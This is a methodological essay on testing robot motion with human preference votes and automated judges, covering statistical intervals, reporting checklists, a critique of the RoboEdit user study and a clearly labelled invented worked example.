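*ROOT* avoids the order problem by having its automated judges rate one policy at a time. Three models (Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V) receive the task description and videos from the left, the right and above, but not the name of the method or its reward function. Each describes what the robot does before rating posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. The panel gave ROOT the highest or joint-highest average on six of seven tasks.

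The ratings for one of those tasks, a robot dog's trot, show how little such an average can reveal:

| Method | Panel's rating (out of 5) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The accuracy is the product of four scores, for staying upright, keeping the required speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A value near zero may therefore mean that the robot walked at the wrong speed, not that its legs moved in the wrong order. Either way, the fault was serious but barely affected the panel's rating of Language to Rewards. ROOT concludes that these ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination, and interprets them alongside the measurements and the human votes.

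In *RobotArena ∞*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the robots' progress, and its ranking of the six policies matched the human ranking exactly. A ranking can be right even when many individual judgements are wrong, because errors average out over many scenes. An automated judge that favours the better of two policies in only 60% of scenes will still rank them correctly about 94% of the time over 70 scenes, if its errors are unrelated. The match therefore supports using Gemini to rank policies across many scenes, but not to decide which of two particular clips looks better.

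Gemini also received the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator, which the human judges did not have. Its scores agreed better with people's when it had both the video and the positions. This makes it a better judge of success, but it may then rely on facts that nobody can see in the clip. For a question about how a walk looks, the team should measure how well the automated judge agrees with people when it has only the video.

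### When the automated judge resembles the training signal

An automated judge that is usually right can be wrong about a large share of the behaviour that training produces. Suppose a robot could learn 1,000 different gaits, of which 100 look cautious to people. A vision-language model accepts all 100 as cautious, but also accepts 90 of the other 900, so it misjudges 9% of all gaits. If training is equally likely to produce any gait that the model accepts, there is a 47% chance (90 in 190) that the result does not look cautious. The error rate is higher after training because training has filtered out the gaits that the model correctly rejects.

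A second automated judge can catch these mistakes only if it doesn't share them. In the table, the second judge is also assumed to recognise all 100 cautious gaits.

| Second automated judge | Wrong gaits that it accepts | Share of accepted gaits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90 | 47% |
| A model that shares half of the mistakes | 45 | 31% |
| A model with unrelated mistakes, also 10% | 9 | 8% |

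Different vision-language models may make similar mistakes because they often learn from similar collections of images and text, and some learn directly from each other. Wang and colleagues' model was trained on GPT-5-mini's answers, so agreement between the two would not be independent evidence that a judgement is correct.

*ROOT* sensibly keeps Gemini 3.1 Pro off the final panel, since that model's comments on the videos guided its search. But if the three panel models judge crab walks much as Gemini does, ROOT still has an advantage over rivals trained without such comments. Only the human raters could show that people liked the result too, and they favoured ROOT by a fairly modest margin.

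A learned critic has the same problem. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* also used its critic, MotionCritic, to improve a movement generator. Over 700 training steps, the average critic score rose from −1.64 to 3.45, but a measure of how well the movements matched the requested action fell from 98% to 92%. New human judges preferred the later movements, so quality did improve, but the critic's score did not reveal the poorer match to the requested action. The paper therefore warns against using MotionCritic for training and evaluation at the same time.

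For the twisted humanoid, the same reasoning makes not only CLIP but also other image-and-text models doubtful as final judges.

### What each check costs

More human votes may cost less than a team expects. If a rater takes two minutes to describe and judge a pair and earns $12 an hour, all 8,749 comparisons in *RobotArena ∞* would cost about $3,500 before the platform's fees, and 200 comparisons would cost $80. For many teams, the larger expense is training more policies and building the questionnaire.

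| Check | Main cost | Doubt about a ten-person test that it removes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of human votes on new clips | Pay, a website and more rollouts | The result came from chance, or from a few unusual people or clips | The question or camera may mislead everyone |
| Human comparisons on real robots at several sites | Hardware, and staff to reset each scene | The result depends on the simulator or on one laboratory | Rare failures may not occur |
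| A learned critic | Thousands of human choices for each type of body | The result depends on the few clips that people watched | The critic may misjudge a new kind of policy |
| A vision-language model | Fees or computing time, and a sample of human votes to test it | The result depends on the few clips that people watched | The model may share mistakes with the training signal |

Automated votes can extend a human test, but only after a correction. Suppose people judge 200 pairs and prefer the new walk in 62% of them, while a model picks it in 68% of the same pairs. The model then judges 2,000 more pairs and picks the new walk in 71% of them. Since the model's figure was 6 points higher than the human figure on the shared pairs, the corrected estimate is 71 − 6 = 65%.

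The 2,000 automated votes make this estimate only slightly more precise. If the model and the people disagreed on 18% of the shared pairs, the standard error falls from 3.4 percentage points with the human votes alone to 3.1 with both. About 40 more human votes would have reduced it by the same amount and cost $16. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on 200 human votes.

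The automated votes are more useful for covering training runs that the human judges never saw. Suppose the 2,000 pairs come from 20 runs, and the model's votes favour the new walk in 18 runs but go against it in the other two. The team can then show people clips from those two runs next. It should also include some clips from the other 18, or it will only find cases where the model wrongly voted against the new walk.

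## Reporting a test and reading someone else's report

Readers can tell how a published win rate was obtained only if the paper describes the test in detail. A paper could report "70% preferred the new walk" after asking ten colleagues about one hand-picked pair of clips, or after asking 400 strangers about random clips from ten training runs.

### What a report has to contain

| What to report | What goes wrong if it is missing |
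|---|---|
| The claim | Readers may take votes for "more twisted" as votes for "better" |
| The exact question, instructions and answer options | Nobody can check whether the wording favoured one clip |
| The baseline, and what information it received | A win over a weak baseline may pass for a win over the best rival |
| How the team drew the clips | Readers may assume that hand-picked clips are typical |
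| The number of training runs, and the clips from each | One lucky run may pass for a reliable method |
| The number of judges and where they came from | Readers can't tell whom the result applies to |
| Judgements per judge | 100 answers from ten people may pass for the answers of 100 people |
| Exclusions: the rule and the number | The team may have removed judges who disagreed with it |
| The number of ties | "75% preferred it" may leave out most of the judges |
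| Counts for each pair and each run | One bad clip or failed run disappears in the average |
| An interval, and how the team calculated it | A lead that chance could explain looks certain |
| Access to the videos | Nobody can check what the judges were responding to |

Most of these facts take only a few words to report, and the counts for each pair can go in an appendix. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* printed its counts, so readers can correct its percentages, but they can only guess how many judgements FoG's 90% is based on.

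*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) has a similar list of what to report for trials of robot policies. It covers the definition of success, the number of trials in each condition, when the trials took place and how the robot's starting conditions relate to those in training. The last item matters for clips too, since a gait that looks natural on the training terrain may look clumsy on a slope.

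Publishing the questionnaire itself is safer than describing it, because descriptions can be wrong. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, compared papers on robot hands with their released code. In eight of the 63 papers with readable code, the paper and the code gave different values. One paper listed a penalty for errors in an object's rotation, but the code set that error to zero. The released code is not always the version that produced the results, so these differences don't prove the results wrong. A team running a preference test can avoid this problem by saving the pages the judges saw and publishing them with the answers.

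### What published reports leave out

Surveys of human-robot interaction research have mostly counted how often studies leave out facts about their participants. Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022), in *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?*, checked 236 studies from the field's main conference between 2019 and 2021. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) gives similar counts for 84 studies.

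The surveys of robot learning count robot trials rather than human judgements. Abuelsamen's covers 113 papers, 89 of which include experiments on a real robot. *PhAIL* (2026) lists 13 papers on robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The closest evidence on the clips themselves comes from research on computer-generated gestures for speaking characters. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, looked closely at 12 papers in that field.

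| Missing information | Studies or papers checked | Share that omit it |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited participants | 236 human-robot interaction studies | 59% |
| Ethics approval | The same 236 | 52% |
| Payment or other compensation | The same 236 | 50% |
| Participants' gender | The same 236 | 26% |
| Participants' nationality | 84 studies of personality and robots | 32% |
| Participants' average age | The same 84 | 31% |
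| Number of trials on the real robot | 89 papers on robot hands | 21% |
| Confidence intervals | 13 papers on instruction-following robots | 100% |
| Which clips the judges saw | 12 papers on generated gestures | 100% |
| The videos themselves | The same 12 | 100% |

The figure for recruitment probably understates the problem, because Cordero and colleagues counted the recruitment method as reported whenever a paper named an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 163 studies that were not online, 122 (75%) did not explain how they found their participants. The figure for ethics approval may be out of date, because the share of studies that mentioned approval rose from 27% in 2019 to 56% in 2021. A study may also have had approval without mentioning it.

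The robot-learning figures need similar caution. If Abuelsamen overlooked a number, the survey counts it as missing, so the true share of omissions may be below 21%. About two thirds of papers since 2025 give a trial count, up from three fifths before, but the most common count is still ten trials per condition. *PhAIL* argues for its own statistical method and sets aside a fourteenth paper that does report intervals, so its 100% is better read as a sign of common practice than as a precise estimate.

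Gesture research also often omits details about judges. *A Review of Evaluation Practices of Gesture Generation in Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wolfert, Robinson and Belpaeme, 2021) covered 22 studies, 16 of which used robots, and found that about half gave no age or gender data. It proposes a reporting checklist to make such studies easier to compare. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to omit details. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of participant diversity, notes that an ethics board may limit the personal questions a study can ask, and recommends saying so in the paper.

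None of these surveys counts how often papers omit the number of judgements per judge or the treatment of ties, so a reader has to check each paper for both.

Full reporting takes little space. *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021) describes two studies with 125 participants each, and gives their ages, genders, continents and typical completion times. It reports that another 23 people failed the attention checks in one study and 40 in the other, so readers can calculate exclusion rates of 16% and 24%. *GestAdapt* (2026), on gestures for humanoid robots, reports 30 participants, 12 random eight-second clips and 95% intervals.

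The videos are worth publishing because other teams can run their own tests on them. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, released more than 750 video clips and 16,000 votes. A team with a new gesture model can show its clips beside these without rebuilding the older models.

### The RoboEdit user study

*RoboEdit* (Guo, Dou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns a video of a human hand handling an object into a video of a robot hand doing the same, meant as training data for robots. The user study compares edited videos, not trained policies, but its report raises the same questions as a preference test of robot behaviour.

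Parts of the design are good. The researchers sampled 30 of their 300 test cases, hid the names of the methods and randomised the order and the sides. Judges saw the original video and a picture of the target robot next to each pair. They chose the better video on each of four criteria: overall quality, how well it preserved the action, how consistent the robot looked and how plausible the contact was. RoboEdit won 92.9% of 240 comparisons on overall quality.

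Those comparisons cover ten baselines, and the paper gives a percentage for each but no counts. Readers can work out most of the counts from the percentages. Against the baseline VACE, for example, RoboEdit won 80.0% on one criterion and 82.2% on the others, which fits 36 and 37 wins out of 45. The reconstructed counts below also reproduce the paper's pooled percentages on all four criteria. The Wilson intervals are for overall quality and assume that every comparison is independent.

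| Baseline | Comparisons | RoboEdit's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACE | 45 | 80.0% | 66% to 89% |
| VINO | 43 or 44 | 100% | 92% to 100% |
| UniVideo | 35 | 94.3% | 81% to 98% |
| OmniWeaving | 20 | 85.0% | 64% to 95% |
| Kiwi-Edit | 17 | 82.4% | 59% to 94% |
| ReCo | 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% |
| EditCtrl, AnyV2V, Mitty and Masquerade | 63 or 64 in total | 100% each | About 80% to 100% each |

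Several of the perfect scores therefore rest on about 16 comparisons, and a true win rate of 81% is compatible with them. The pooled 92.9% also depends on the mix of baselines, because six of the ten never won on overall quality. The figure against VACE alone is 80%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Guo and colleagues do not say how many judges took part. Each questionnaire contained 60 comparisons, so 240 comparisons would fill four questionnaires, perhaps from only four judges. In that case, each judge made about 11 of the 45 comparisons with VACE. If answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.3, those 45 comparisons provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval for VACE widens to roughly 50% to 94%.

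RoboEdit also received nine images of the target robot at different moments of the video, while most baselines received one. In the automatic benchmark, Guo and colleagues ran VACE, VINO and UniVideo with one image and with nine. These three also have the most comparisons in the user study, so its table may combine the two versions of each. Reporting the nine-image versions separately would give the fairest comparison.

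For Masquerade, the 100% may partly reflect broken videos. It produced complete output in only 227 of the 300 test cases. The rest were partial, partly black or missing, so a random sample of 30 cases would include about seven of them. It is unclear from the description of the user study whether judges saw any.

The four criteria add less evidence than they seem to. RoboEdit's pooled win rates on them are all between 92.5% and 95.4%, perhaps because judges who liked a video chose it on every criterion. Nagy and colleagues describe a gesture test in which people rated how well movements matched the speech. Those ratings correlated above 0.5 with ratings of how human the movements looked, although people had been told to ignore that.

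The judges were volunteers who gave consent and could stop at any time. Guo and colleagues themselves considered the task minimal-risk and did not seek ethics review. They at least disclosed this, whereas half of human-robot interaction studies don't mention ethics approval.

The table supports the claim that a small group of volunteers usually preferred RoboEdit's videos, and almost always did so against the weaker baselines. It can't show how large the lead over VACE is, how the baselines rank against each other or whether people in general would agree.

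### An invented test from claim to published paragraph

Everything in the following example is invented, including the counts. A team has trained a simulated humanoid with the text instruction "twisted". Before it collects any votes, it writes down its plan:

- **Claim:** the instruction makes the humanoid's posture visibly more twisted.
- **Baseline:** the same method, trained without the instruction.
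- **Question:** "In which video is the robot's body more twisted?" The answers are left, right and no difference. The instructions explain that "twisted" means the shoulders and hips face in different directions.
- **Clips:** the team trains each method five times and draws four skills at random from each run, which gives 20 pairs of eight-second clips. Clips from the new method's first run appear only with clips from the baseline's first run, and so on, so that the pairs form five separate blocks.
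- **Judges:** 30 crowd workers each judge all 20 pairs.
- **Catch pairs:** five extra pairs show one robot moving and one standing still, and ask which one moved. The team replaces anyone who gets more than one wrong.
- **Main result:** the new method's share of all judgements, with ties in the total. The team will claim success if the whole 95% interval is above 50%.

Four people fail the catch pairs, and the team recruits four others. The 30 remaining judges give 600 answers:

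| Block | New method | Baseline | No difference | New method's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 12 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 91 | 17 | 12 | 76% |
| 3 | 86 | 20 | 14 | 72% |
| 4 | 95 | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| 5 | 80 | 25 | 15 | 67% |
| All | 450 | 88 | 62 | 75% |

The team computes the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole judges and whole blocks 10,000 times. Each block has its own four pairs, so the clips don't need to be resampled separately. If the judges' personal shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the interval runs from about 67% to 83%. Treating all 600 answers as independent would have given 71% to 78%.

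Five blocks are few for a bootstrap, so the team also calculates a t-interval from the five percentages in the table. It runs from 68% to 82%, which is close enough to leave the conclusion unchanged. The team can now write its results paragraph:

> Thirty judges compared the new method with the same method trained without the instruction "twisted". They answered the question "In which video is the robot's body more twisted?" with left, right or no difference, so the test measures how twisted the posture looks, not whether people like it. Five training runs per method supplied the clips, with four randomly drawn skills from each run. The judges were crowd workers paid $2 for about ten minutes, and each judged all 20 pairs. Four other people failed more than one of five attention checks and were replaced. The judges chose the new method in 450 of 600 judgements (75%) and the baseline in 88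 (15%), and saw no difference in 62 (10%). A bootstrap over judges and training runs gives a 95% interval of 67% to 83% for the new method's share. That share was between 67% and 82% in each of the five blocks of runs, and the overall share falls to 71% when the four excluded people are included. The university's ethics board approved the study. The appendix contains the full instructions and the counts for each pair, and all clips and anonymous answers are online.

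Without the ties, the new method's win rate would be 450 of 538 judgements, or 84%.

### If one training run had failed

Suppose the new method's fifth training run had failed and the humanoid had learned a stretched posture. Suppose also that the judges in that block chose the new method 12 times and the baseline 90 times, and saw no difference 18 times. The new method's total would fall to 382 of 600, or 64%.

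If the team treats the answers as independent, the interval is 60% to 67%, which still looks like a clear win. The bootstrap interval is about 36% to 82%, so the team can no longer claim success under its own rule. A third of the bootstrap draws leave out the failed block, but about a quarter include it at least twice, and two copies lower the new method's share to about 50%.

The interval alone would be a poor summary, since the method did not produce a vague or slightly twisted posture. It worked in four runs and failed in one. The team should replace the sentence about the five blocks with something like this:

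> In four of the five blocks, the judges chose the new method 72% to 82% of the time. In the fifth, where the humanoid had learned a stretched posture, they chose it 10% of the time.

The claim then changes from "the instruction makes the posture visibly more twisted" to "the instruction can make the posture visibly more twisted, but training sometimes fails". The failure rate remains very uncertain, because one failure in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%. Even in the first version of the test, where all five runs succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 43%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns against relying on single figures from a few runs. More training runs would reduce the uncertainty. For example, four failures in 20 runs would narrow the range to between 8% and 42%. Adding judges would not narrow it.

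The failed run has to stay in, because the stretched posture is a result of the method, not an accident. Leaving it out would give 370 of 480 judgements, or 77%, which is higher than the 75% from the test in which every run succeeded. The team can fairly replace a run that stopped because a computer crashed, provided that it applies the same rule to the baseline and mentions the replacement in the paper.
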